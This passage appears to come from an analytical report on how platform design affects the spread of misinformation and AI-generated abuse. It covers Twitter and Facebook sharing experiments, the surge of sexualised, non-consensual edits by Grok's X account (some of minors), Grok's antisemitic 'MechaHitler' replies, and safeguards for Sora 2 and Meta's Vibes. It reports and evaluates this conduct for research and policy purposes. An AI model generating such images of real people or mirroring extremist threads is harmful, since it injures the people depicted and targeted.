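Visits from Twitter to the outlets' own websites also fell, and liberal outlets lost more. A platform that adds the same friction for everyone can therefore change which outlets get readers, even if it doesn't intend to favour either side.

Ershov and Morales judge that the policy failed because it did not reduce misinformation relative to factual news and it slowed one side's news more than the other's. That judgment depends on the policy's goal. Suppose less factual outlets get 100 retweets and other outlets get 900, and the policy cuts these by 10% and 16% respectively. Retweets of the less factual outlets fall from 100 to 90, but their share of the total rises from 10% to 10.6%. The balance of news is slightly worse, but fewer people see the less factual outlets' stories. For a false picture of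 an explosion, the number of people who see it matters more than its share of the feed. The ratings also apply to whole outlets, and an outlet with a poor record publishes true stories too, so the study doesn't show how much the sharing of false stories changed.

The 15% fall was in total retweets, so it already includes any that the button prevented further along a cascade. An evaluator who treated it as a 15% cut in R would count that effect twice. If R started at 0.9, such a cut would shrink the expected cascade from 10 shares to 4.3, a fall of 57% instead of the 15% observed.

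### Measures that depend on content

An earlier version of the study, which Ershov and Morales released in 2021, also covered a change Facebook made to its ranking of posts during the same election. On Facebook, sharing fell more for less factual outlets than for factual ones, the reverse of the pattern on Twitter. A ranking system can use information about a post or its source to set how prominently it appears, whereas the retweet button worked the same way for all posts and left users to choose which ones to share.

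Corrections attached to individual posts are another selective measure. On Twitter, now X, volunteers can write a "Community Note" that appears under a misleading post if enough other contributors find it helpful. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (2024) estimates that a note cuts retweets of the post by 49%, about three times the average fall that Ershov and Morales measured. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the 49% covers only posts that received a note, after the note appeared. Many of a post's retweets may happen before its note is written and rated.

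### Facebook feeds without reshared posts

During the 2020 election, a group of academics working with Meta tried to follow what happened to people who saw fewer shared posts, which none of these studies did. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook showed 14.6 million adult users in the United States an invitation to complete surveys and share data on their activity, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed. Several experiments drew their participants from these volunteers.

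In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of participants for three months. The other participants kept their usual feeds.

The change cut the proportion of political news in the feed by more than half, according to the research team's own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, from 2.6% of the average feed to about 1.8%.

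Removing reshares cut political news in general by a larger proportion than it cut untrustworthy content because, as Andrew Guess explained, trustworthy sources are even more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones. Participants without reshares also knew less about the news, although Guess and colleagues are unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users. Other posts filled the gaps in the feed. People saw more uncivil content, according to a report in the journal *Science* quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*.

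Participants who lost reshares did not move to other social networks in significant numbers, and they spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. Both groups were unusually heavy users. Iyer reports that the group without reshares spent 64% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the control group spent 73% more.

Guess and colleagues had expected political polarisation to fall, because people would see inflammatory material less often. They found no significant effect on polarisation or on any other political attitude they measured, including trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate and support for political violence.

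The experiment measures how seeing fewer reshared posts affects one person when everyone else's feed stays the same. Participants' friends continued to reshare, so posts travelled through the rest of the network much as before. The experiment therefore can't show how much less a post would spread if Facebook removed resharing for everyone. If opinions shift mainly because whole circles of friends see and discuss the same story, changing the feeds of scattered volunteers would miss most of the effect.

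The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### Facebook's emergency measures

A more specific criticism is that Facebook was also changing everyone else's feeds at the time. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, some designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while these changes could have had an effect.

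Bagchi and colleagues were criticizing another experiment from the same project, which replaced Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one, which seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. But the usual feed was under emergency rules for part of the experiment. If those rules lowered its share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough because the emergency period only partly overlapped with the experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently. *Science* published the criticism as a letter. In an accompanying editorial, the journal's editors accepted that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to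 a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The same problem affects the experiment on reshares, though probably in the opposite direction. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, so the 30.6% fall is a fair estimate for those three months. But the control group's feeds had probably already lost some of their viral misinformation, so there was less for removing reshares to take out. In an ordinary month the same change might remove more, and any effect on opinions could be larger.

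The emergency measures also provide evidence. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Only 1.2% of these posts had 100 or more reshares, but they received over half of the views. They included about 114,000 posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The table gives the average number of reshares for posts with at least 100.

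| Period | Emergency measures | False posts | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October 2020 | few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 2021 | many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When Facebook began its first round of measures, the average false post lost 36% of its reshares, compared with 8% for political posts and 2% for all posts. Views of widely shared false posts fell from around 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. The number of such posts then rose about tenfold in the first half of December, as Facebook withdrew the measures.

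This pattern is much more selective than the one that followed Twitter's new button. One likely reason is that Facebook could read the posts and knew which ones fact-checkers had rated false. At least one of the measures, a "virality circuit breaker", was designed specifically to slow the spread of misinformation.

The evidence still rests only on timing. The number of widely shared false posts had been falling since July, months before the first round of measures, and views of them jumped the day after the election, while the measures were still in place. González-Bailón and colleagues think a general tightening of moderation is the simplest explanation for the decline, since interest in politics should have been rising as the election approached. The academics asked Meta for more detail about the measures but didn't receive it, so they can't say which ones worked.

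The study also found that Facebook's regular rules reduced the visibility of pages (public profiles for organisations and celebrities) and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but did not apply the same penalty to ordinary users. Users started 89% of the posts that fact-checkers rated false, and these posts spread through long chains of friends. Fewer than 1% of users accounted for most of the resharing. A social network could leave a similar gap if it limited the reach of its image generator's official account but let users save the images and post them from their own accounts.

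### From exposure to harm

The reshare experiment may have left opinions unchanged because it removed too little untrustworthy content. A fall from 26 untrustworthy posts in 1,000 to 18 is hard to notice. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test from the same project. Researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in the feed by about 70% on both platforms for several months, and again found no measurable effect on the attitudes and beliefs they tracked. Most people had seen little of this content before the test, but the result was the same for participants who had seen a lot.

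This makes it harder to argue that the first experiment was simply too weak. It fits Simon and Altay's doubts about how easily content persuades people, and it is a reason not to assume that each prevented view of a false political story prevents a fixed amount of harm. But both experiments studied the same election and relied on volunteers whose views may have formed over many years. They also measured averages. If a false story leads one viewer in 100,000 to threaten an election official, the harm is serious, but a survey of several thousand people would almost certainly miss it.

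Some harms don't depend on lasting opinions. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon coincided with a brief fall in share prices, which a survey weeks later would not have detected. Slowing the spread of such a picture by even an hour gives officials time to deny the story.

Keeping people from seeing an intimate image helps the person pictured, even if no viewer's attitudes change. But a percentage fall in forwards is a poor guide to who still sees the image. Even under WhatsApp's strictest limit, a pupil could forward it to a group chat with the whole class.

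## Grok on X: image generation with automatic public posting

Limits on forwarding and resharing act on material that people have already posted, but Grok's account on X both generated pictures and published each one as soon as it was ready. By the end of 2025, a user could tag the account in a reply to someone else's photo and ask for a change, such as different clothes. The account then posted the edited picture in the thread.

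xAI also offered the same image model in private. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which sets out the findings of an investigation into X and xAI, distinguishes the public account from a chatbot built into X and from a standalone app and website. The account's pictures were public by default. Other people could see what a user made with the chatbot or the app only if that user shared it. The case is therefore close to the earlier example of one model behind a private app and a public account, although the rules on what each product would generate also differed.

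The images usually appeared under posts by people who hadn't asked for them. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 93% were replies to a post by a different user. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image, and the rest included ordinary questions. Bouchaud also examined 20,000 of the account's images, of which only 6% showed a recognisable public figure. Most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, whose followers were among the people most likely to open the thread.

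### Timeline of features and restrictions

The dates below come mainly from what the two companies told the Canadian regulator.

| Date | Change | Product |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Users can ask for images from a text description | Public account |
| About April 2025 | Users can ask for edits to photographs | Public account |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, keeps faces closer to the original | All products |
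| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures | X, leading to the Grok website |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok | X |
| 8 January 2026 | Only paying users can ask for images; xAI says it also blocks sexualised images of real people | Public account |
| 14 January 2026 | X announces a block on images of real people in revealing clothing; xAI says it extends its own block | Public account; chatbot and standalone app |

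The button was available by 26 December, when Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) described it and noted that X's mobile app had offered similar editing since at least April. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) quoted a user who had decided by 25 December to stop posting pictures on X. Some reports date the button to 29 December, which is when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, began its count of Grok's images. Unlike Grok's account, the button took users to the Grok website, where they could download the edited picture or choose to post it.

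The January restrictions were less complete than the announcements suggested. According to TechSpot, the paywall stopped free users from tagging the account, but other ways to edit pictures on X stayed open to them. The standalone app still generated pictures without a subscription, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January. (Some sources give that date for the paywall too, probably because of time zones.)

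Accounts also differ on what changed for paying users on 8 January. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it stopped the account from making sexualised images of identifiable people that day, but Futurism reported that paying users could still get them. X's announcement of 14 January also covered paying users, and was made under pressure from British and European regulators. According to Matthews (2026), it did not mention the standalone website, where Bouchaud could still generate photorealistic nudity.

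### How many images were sexualised

Estimates of the sexualised share of the account's images range from 41% to 85%, partly because researchers counted different things. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. Their 41% figure leaves out men and children.

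The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition of sexualised images, which included any image of a man, woman or child in swimwear or underwear. It classified 12,995 images as sexualised in a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million that the account made between 29 December and 8 January. That scales up to about 3 million sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports these results.

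Bouchaud's 20,000 images dated from slightly earlier, and 8,500 users had requested them. A Google model classified what each image showed, and Bouchaud checked 100 by hand. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fourth count. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

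| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | People in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
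| Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 190,000 (implied) | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

Sampling error explains very little of the spread. In a random sample of 20,000, it would move the Center's 65% by less than one percentage point. It matters more for rare images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that 2% includes ordinary pictures. A manual check of those 400 or so images found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire.

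Oh's count may have missed many images. It implies a total of about 190,000 a day, whereas the New York Times total averages 489,000 a day. Unless output was low on the day Oh chose, the collection covered less than half of that day's images. Even so, Oh's figure is far higher than that for the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes, which averaged 79 new images an hour. If that was the average for each site, Grok made about 17 times as many as all five together, or about 85 times as many if it was their combined output.

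### Sexualised and non-consensual images

None of the shares in the table measures consent. A bikini picture may show an invented character or a person who asked for it, as Musk did with a picture of himself. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, observed in January that adult-content creators were asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures to attract attention. These pictures made up a sizeable part of the images visible on X by then, and some of the creators were AI-generated.

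Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI content, conservatively estimated that the stream of images it was watching on 31 December contained about one non-consensual image a minute. The Center's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The two figures differ in coverage, dates and definition, so comparing them can't show what share of the images lacked consent.

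Nearly all mentions of Grok's account in replies came from someone other than the author of the original post, which suggests that a high share of the edited images were made without the consent of the person pictured. But those mentions include questions as well as image requests, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its picture. An evaluator could get a better estimate by sampling edited images of identifiable people, checking the threads for signs of consent, and asking some of the people pictured.

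Counts of sexualised images can also miss abuse. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Such a picture can humiliate her without meeting any of the definitions in the table.

### Possible causes of the surge

Automatic public posting can't explain the timing of the surge by itself, because the account had published edited photographs since about April 2025. The fourteenfold rise that Conger and colleagues found doesn't measure the effect of the new button either, because the button was available for most of their "before" period, 22 to 30 December. They also counted images posted by the account, whereas the button's direct output went to the Grok website. The button could still have raised that count indirectly, by showing people that Grok could edit any picture on X.

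Musk's posts came just before the largest rise, but output had probably started growing earlier. The Center's total of about 4.6 million covers the same days as the New York Times total of 4.4 million, plus 29 and 30 December. Allowing for rounding, the difference implies roughly 120,000 to 220,000 images on those two days, out of 311,762 in the nine days to 30 December. Daily output would have at least doubled before Musk posted and at least quadrupled afterwards. This is a rough estimate, because the two totals may not come from identical data. AI Forensics also reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December.

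Grok may have started to fulfil more requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the problem "snowballed" when Grok "apparently began granting" many requests to alter other people's pictures. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had recently complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generation. X and xAI instead told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards. AI Forensics disputes this because it found that simple, direct requests worked.

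The rise in images doesn't show whether people made more requests or Grok fulfilled a larger share of them, because the number of images posted is the number of requests multiplied by the share fulfilled. If Grok had gone from fulfilling 30% of requests to fulfilling 90%, requests would have needed to rise less than fivefold to produce fourteen times as many images. Only the companies know how many requests the account refused or ignored. An ordinary safety test, run daily with the same requests, would have detected such a change in the share fulfilled.

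A public account with a low failure rate would have had far fewer harmful pictures to publish. When reporters tested ChatGPT, it refused to change the clothes of real people into sexualised attire, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). (Indicator notes that people have used OpenAI's and Google's chatbots for such images too, so one refusal doesn't establish a low failure rate.)

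Free access can't have started the surge either, because the account's image features were free from the beginning, with daily limits. But it probably made the surge larger. AI Forensics found that verified users made only 22% of images before the paywall, so most came from people who had paid nothing.

Public posting probably increased the effect of these other causes, since users could see and build on pictures that a private app would have shown only to the person who requested them. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) describes threads in which one user obtained a mildly sexual picture of a celebrity and others asked for more explicit versions, which it interprets as a sign of "collaboration and competition".

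Some users also seem to have wanted the person pictured to see the result. On 3 January, one user made about 50 sexualised images of women from workplace photographs and screenshots of video meetings. The user tagged one of the women in posts containing the images, and she later deleted her account. A private generator could have made the same images, but the user would have had to harass her separately.

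The same visibility made the abuse easier to notice. Indicator quotes a member of a Telegram group for sexual deepfakes who complained that too much public use under women's posts would ruin Grok for everyone, and said people should do it in private groups. Journalists and researchers could count the account's images within days, but had far less information about the app. X restricted the account within two weeks of the surge. This supports the earlier argument about detecting misuse on public channels, although the account posted millions more images after the companies had noticed the problem.

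xAI could estimate the effect of the channel more directly by comparing the account with the app over the same days. Musk's publicity advertised Grok in general, so it should have raised requests in both. Suppose that sexualised requests rose fourteenfold on the account and fivefold in the app. Publicity and other shared causes could account for the fivefold rise, and the remaining factor of 2.8 would reflect something specific to the account, such as imitation, an audience or different refusal rules. To separate those, xAI would have to apply the same rules to both products.

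No such comparison is public. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made with the standalone app. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok in January, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can normally see a private conversation only if its user has shared a link, so these conversations may differ greatly from the rest. They do show that the private products could produce more explicit content than anything in the public replies.

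### Measurements after the restrictions

Another sample from AI Forensics provides the best evidence on the restrictions. The share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half between 25 December and 1 January to less than 10% by 13–14 January. Most of this drop came before X announced its block late on 14 January, so the announcement can't have caused it.

The timing fits xAI's statement that it had blocked sexualised images on the account six days earlier. But paying users may have asked for different things from free users, and requests for bikini pictures may have been declining on their own, as Indicator had predicted on about 9 January.

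The paywall would mainly have affected the number of images. If verified users had kept making as many as before and nobody had subscribed to continue, total output would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues report a significant reduction but give no percentage. If total output fell by 78% and the share of images showing minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have fallen to about 4% of its original level. This estimate relies on two partial measurements, and new subscribers would make the true figure higher.

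X gave the Canadian regulator a much smaller estimate, reporting in March that its actions had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator objected that X hadn't given the original number of violations, so nobody could tell how many remained. X may also have counted only breaches of its own rules, which might not include every bikini picture.

A paywall does little to stop someone who already subscribes. Ashley St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her had been verified before the change. The deepfakes expert Henry Ajder said that payment details are easy to falsify and can help identify a user only after the image has been made. Like the prompts and forwarding limits described earlier, the paywall probably deterred casual users more than determined ones.

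Tests after 14 January found that Grok still produced some sexualised images. Conger and colleagues observed that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in less revealing swimwear. AI Forensics could still generate sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January. Neither group reported what share of a fixed set of requests Grok fulfilled, so these results don't give a failure rate.

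The restriction on the account had removed automatic publication, but users could still post output from the private products to X themselves. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a video someone made with Grok Imagine and shared on X, which showed St. Clair dancing in a bikini.

No study seems to have measured how many users moved from the account to the app or to other sites after the restrictions. On the 4chan board where *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found displacement in 2025, people post requests and wait for another user to fulfil them. Some of Grok's casual users may have stopped when the restrictions came in, because they would have lost the immediate reply as well as the free service.

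In April 2026 X added Grok editing to the box where users write their own posts, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. Even if the model is the same, this channel differs from tagging the Grok account because the user can look at the edited picture before posting it, and it appears under the user's name instead of Grok's. Both differences could deter some people, for the reasons given in the discussion of reconsideration prompts, but no published count shows whether they did.

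### Views and removal

These studies all count images, but none reports how many people saw them, so the case provides no direct measurement of reach. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention Grok's images, and news of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was also filling social media feeds at about that time.

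The number of images is a poor guide to the number of views, because a reply in an obscure thread may have almost no audience. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women got 100,000 views, and the rest got 10 each. The 1,800 popular images would have had 180 million views in total, and the others about 18 million. A safeguard that stopped half of the images but none of the popular ones would have prevented less than 5% of the views. Even views are a poor measure of the harm to the women pictured, for the reasons given earlier.

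X has the records needed to measure reach, but outside researchers have had trouble getting its data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the research group AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for data to study tools that undress people in photographs. X refused, with wording it had also sent to other applicants. By contrast, Apple and Google made it relatively easy to get data from their app stores.

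On 15 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate checked whether the 101 sexualised images of children it had found were still public, between 7 and 17 days after Grok's account had posted them. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that 29 were. The check doesn't show when the other 72 were removed, which matters because most of an image's views may come in its first hours.

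X also told the Canadian regulator that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. This figure includes only posts that someone noticed and reported and that X agreed broke the rules, so it is a poor measure of how many such images Canadians saw.

X and xAI responded slowly for companies that controlled both the generator and the network. They started their crisis procedure on 28 December but did not introduce the main technical restrictions until 8 January. Every image in the Center's count dates from that period. At the average rate in the New York Times figures, each extra day meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. The companies searched for and removed harmful posts in the meantime, but switching off image replies on the first day would have prevented far more harm than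 faster removal.

### xAI's decision not to assess the account separately

Before the surge, xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not those of the public account. It told the regulator that a separate assessment was unnecessary because the account involved no new processing of data. In its view, the account was just "an alternative means of access" to two existing services, image generation and posting on X.

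The Privacy Commissioner of Canada agreed that the account did not process data in any new way, but concluded that xAI should still have assessed it separately. Everyone who could read the thread could see a picture the account posted, so it affected privacy differently from a picture in the standalone app. In its assessment, xAI had recognised that people could use Grok for sexual exploitation and blackmail. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as low risk, given the existing safeguards, and did not consider what would happen if many users asked for them.

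An assessment of Grok's X account could have covered questions that don't arise for a private app, such as how quickly users would copy one another's requests, whether people could keep Grok from replying to their photographs, and who could switch off image replies during a surge. The companies' reasoning leaves out these questions, much as a safety test limited to outputs would, because it implies that a combination of components needs no further test if each has already passed.

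### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had already had a failure that it attributed to the public account and not to the model. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later apologised and blamed an update to software "upstream" of the account, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

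According to xAI, the update took effect late on 7 July and mistakenly restored some old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI paused the account's replies, removed the old code and published the new instructions.

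If that explanation is correct, the channel affected the model's input as well as who saw its output. Grok followed instructions to match the tone of a hostile thread, and its reply went back into the thread, where other users could respond and tag Grok again. A test of the model with neutral questions, or without those instructions, could have missed the fault.

This explanation comes from xAI, the company responsible, and may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another change the weekend before the incident, when xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek also concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI could test its explanation by running the same model on the same threads with and without the restored instructions. If the model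 produced antisemitic replies only with those instructions, they were necessary for the failure, though training could still have determined how the model responded to them.

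## Image and video generators in other channels

Grok's account published its pictures automatically, but on other social platforms with built-in generators, the user often decides whether to post the result. A platform can then have one rule for generating a picture and another for posting it.

### Rules on making and rules on posting

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the written rules of 40 popular social platforms. Between April and June 2025 they collected 2,518 web pages, including terms of service, help pages and company blogs, and kept 431 passages about AI-made content. Seventeen of the platforms had their own generative tools, and 14 of those described controls on what the tools could produce. These controls closely resembled those of generators with no social network attached.

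The rules on posting were less consistent. Ten of the 14 had rules on how users could publish the output, and these usually made the user responsible for checking that it was suitable. Nine labelled the output automatically when someone shared it, and five added watermarks that other sites could detect. Only LinkedIn and TikTok described a further safety check at the moment of posting. (Facebook, Instagram and Threads count separately although Meta owns all three, so the five platforms with watermarks belong to just three companies.)

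Of these measures, only the further check could stop a harmful picture from reaching an audience after the generator's own filters miss it. A label shows viewers where a picture came from, and a rule about responsibility mainly helps the platform punish someone afterwards. X is in none of these four groups. But the pages date from months before the surge on Grok's account, and xAI may have had relevant rules on its own site, which the study didn't cover.

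What platforms do can also differ from their written rules. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that platforms often fail to label AI-made content even when the file carries standard data about its origin. Anyone who uses labels to compare how far AI-made and other posts spread would therefore put unlabelled AI posts in the wrong group.

A few platforms directly limit the reach of AI-generated content. Medium, a site for essays and articles, lets users post fully AI-generated articles but doesn't recommend them to a wider audience. If those articles get few readers, the cause may be Medium's rules more than readers' tastes.

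The study also mentions a small test by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that bans AI-generated answers. The site tried showing users a banner reminding them of the ban before they posted. The company reported that users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated and that the banner had no significant effect on how many questions got answers. But some users may have become better at disguising AI-written answers, as some Twitter users did with their insults.

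### Sora 2 with and without a feed

OpenAI offered the same video model, Sora 2, through a social app and an API. It published the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) when it launched the app and website on 30 September 2025. The API followed on 6 October, according to TechInformed (2026). Videos made in the app appeared in its public feed only if the user chose to post them.

Automatic filters checked each request, then the frames and sound of the finished video. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to videos in the feed, which was meant to suit teenagers whatever the viewer's age. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists material that the company could remove from sharing. Besides graphic sex and violence, the list includes criticism of people's appearance, dangerous challenges that children might copy, and low-quality videos made as "engagement bait". Many of these videos would do little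 harm if only their makers saw them.

A filter on the feed can be stricter than one that blocks videos before the user receives them, because its mistakes harm users less. A user whose harmless video is wrongly kept out of the feed still has it and can show it to friends.

The API was stricter about what users could make. According to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, a guide for programmers, all output had to be suitable for people under 18, and requests could not include real people. The app allowed real people under certain conditions:

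| | Social app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of real people | Allowed if the person had opted in | Blocked |
| Uploaded photos showing faces | Allowed by March 2026 if the user stated that everyone shown had consented | Rejected |
| Content unsuitable for under-18s | Stricter limits for teenagers and the public feed | Blocked for everyone |
| Control after generation | OpenAI could remove a post from the feed | The customer could download the file and publish it elsewhere |

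The guide doesn't explain the difference, but control over the finished video is a likely reason. In the app, people could record their face and voice, choose who could use them, and see and delete any video that featured them, including drafts other users hadn't posted. With the API, OpenAI couldn't delete a video that a customer had already published on another site. The more public product therefore had the less strict rule on real people, probably because it gave them a way to consent and object.

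That protection had a gap by the end. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, describes a feature that let users upload photos of family and friends if they stated that they had consent. OpenAI applied its strictest filters to these videos and always added a watermark when users shared them. But it relied on the user's word about consent, and someone making an abusive video has a reason to lie. The notice mentions a right to inspect drafts only for people who had registered their likeness, not for people in uploaded photos, who might not have had an account.

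It is unclear how easily people could trace videos that left the app. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised a visible watermark on all outputs at launch and hidden data about each video's origin. Within two weeks, Roboin Blog (2025), a small technology blog, reported that videos from the API had no visible watermark. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a LessWrong forum post, disputes the claim about hidden data, based on one user's tests. Neither source is a systematic audit. If the blog was right, the videos over which OpenAI had the least control had no visible mark to help viewers recognise them.

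OpenAI published test results for its filters, but not for each channel. Testers collected thousands of requests designed to get around the safeguards, generated videos with a version of the model trained to comply, and checked which videos the filters blocked. The filters missed 4.9% of unsafe videos in the violence category and 0.3% in the self-harm category. For sexual content, they missed 1.6% when the video used a real person's likeness and 4.0% when it didn't. They wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of harmless videos, depending on the category.

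These figures describe only the check on finished videos. The complete system probably failed less often, because the filter on requests would have stopped some attempts earlier. The results also don't show how many of the missed videos the feed's stricter thresholds would have kept out. OpenAI could easily have tested this by running the same videos through the feed's filters and reporting a second set of percentages.

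On 24 March 2026, the day after its notice about uploaded photos, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a great deal of computing power and that the company wanted to narrow its focus. A spokesperson gave similar reasons in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website. The API closed on 24 September.

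The stated reasons don't include safety, so the closure isn't evidence that the safeguards failed. There is also little evidence that they worked, because OpenAI's notices include no figures for how many people saw harmful posts or how quickly the company removed them.

### Meta's feed of AI videos

Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a similar feed of AI-generated videos in the Meta AI app. As in Sora, making a video and posting it are separate steps. According to Meta's help pages, a posted video is public and appears in the feeds of both the Meta AI and Vibes apps, on the user's profile and in search results. Other users can remix it into a new video.

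Remixing makes a cascade harder to evaluate. A digital fingerprint can find identical copies, but a remix can turn a harmless video into a humiliating one, so each version needs its own check. Removing the first video may not remove the other versions.

According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, users can reserve their likeness for themselves or let approved followers, mutual followers, or anyone on the apps use it. Meta notifies people when someone uses their likeness, and they can delete the resulting posts and unposted drafts. In December 2025, Grok's account did not require people's permission to use their likeness.

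However, permission covers any future video, so the person agrees without seeing how they will appear. Somebody who chooses "everyone" may be happy to appear as an astronaut but not in a sexual joke. They can delete the video, but others may have already seen it or shared it to another app. Withdrawing a likeness doesn't remove earlier videos, so the person has to delete each one separately.

A social network can also give a generator more information. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, from July 2026, says the company's new image model draws on Instagram for "social context". An evaluator who tested such a model without its Instagram connection could miss harms and protections that depend on that information.

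### Forums where users post their own output

Forums such as 4chan have no official generator. Their users make images and videos with other tools and post them, sometimes at other users' request. Two studies measured this activity on different 4chan boards.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* covers one board for 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. It identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, or about 590 a day. Around a third were videos, most of them five to eight seconds long. The most prolific user produced 780 items, about 3% of the total.

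People who weren't celebrities made up 55.8% of those pictured, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of that difference arises because MrDeepFakes, the site that much of the earlier research studied, allowed only celebrities as targets. The split is also approximate, because an AI system sorted the images and was right about 88% of the time on a sample of 100. It counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, so the remaining group consists mostly of people with small audiences or none.

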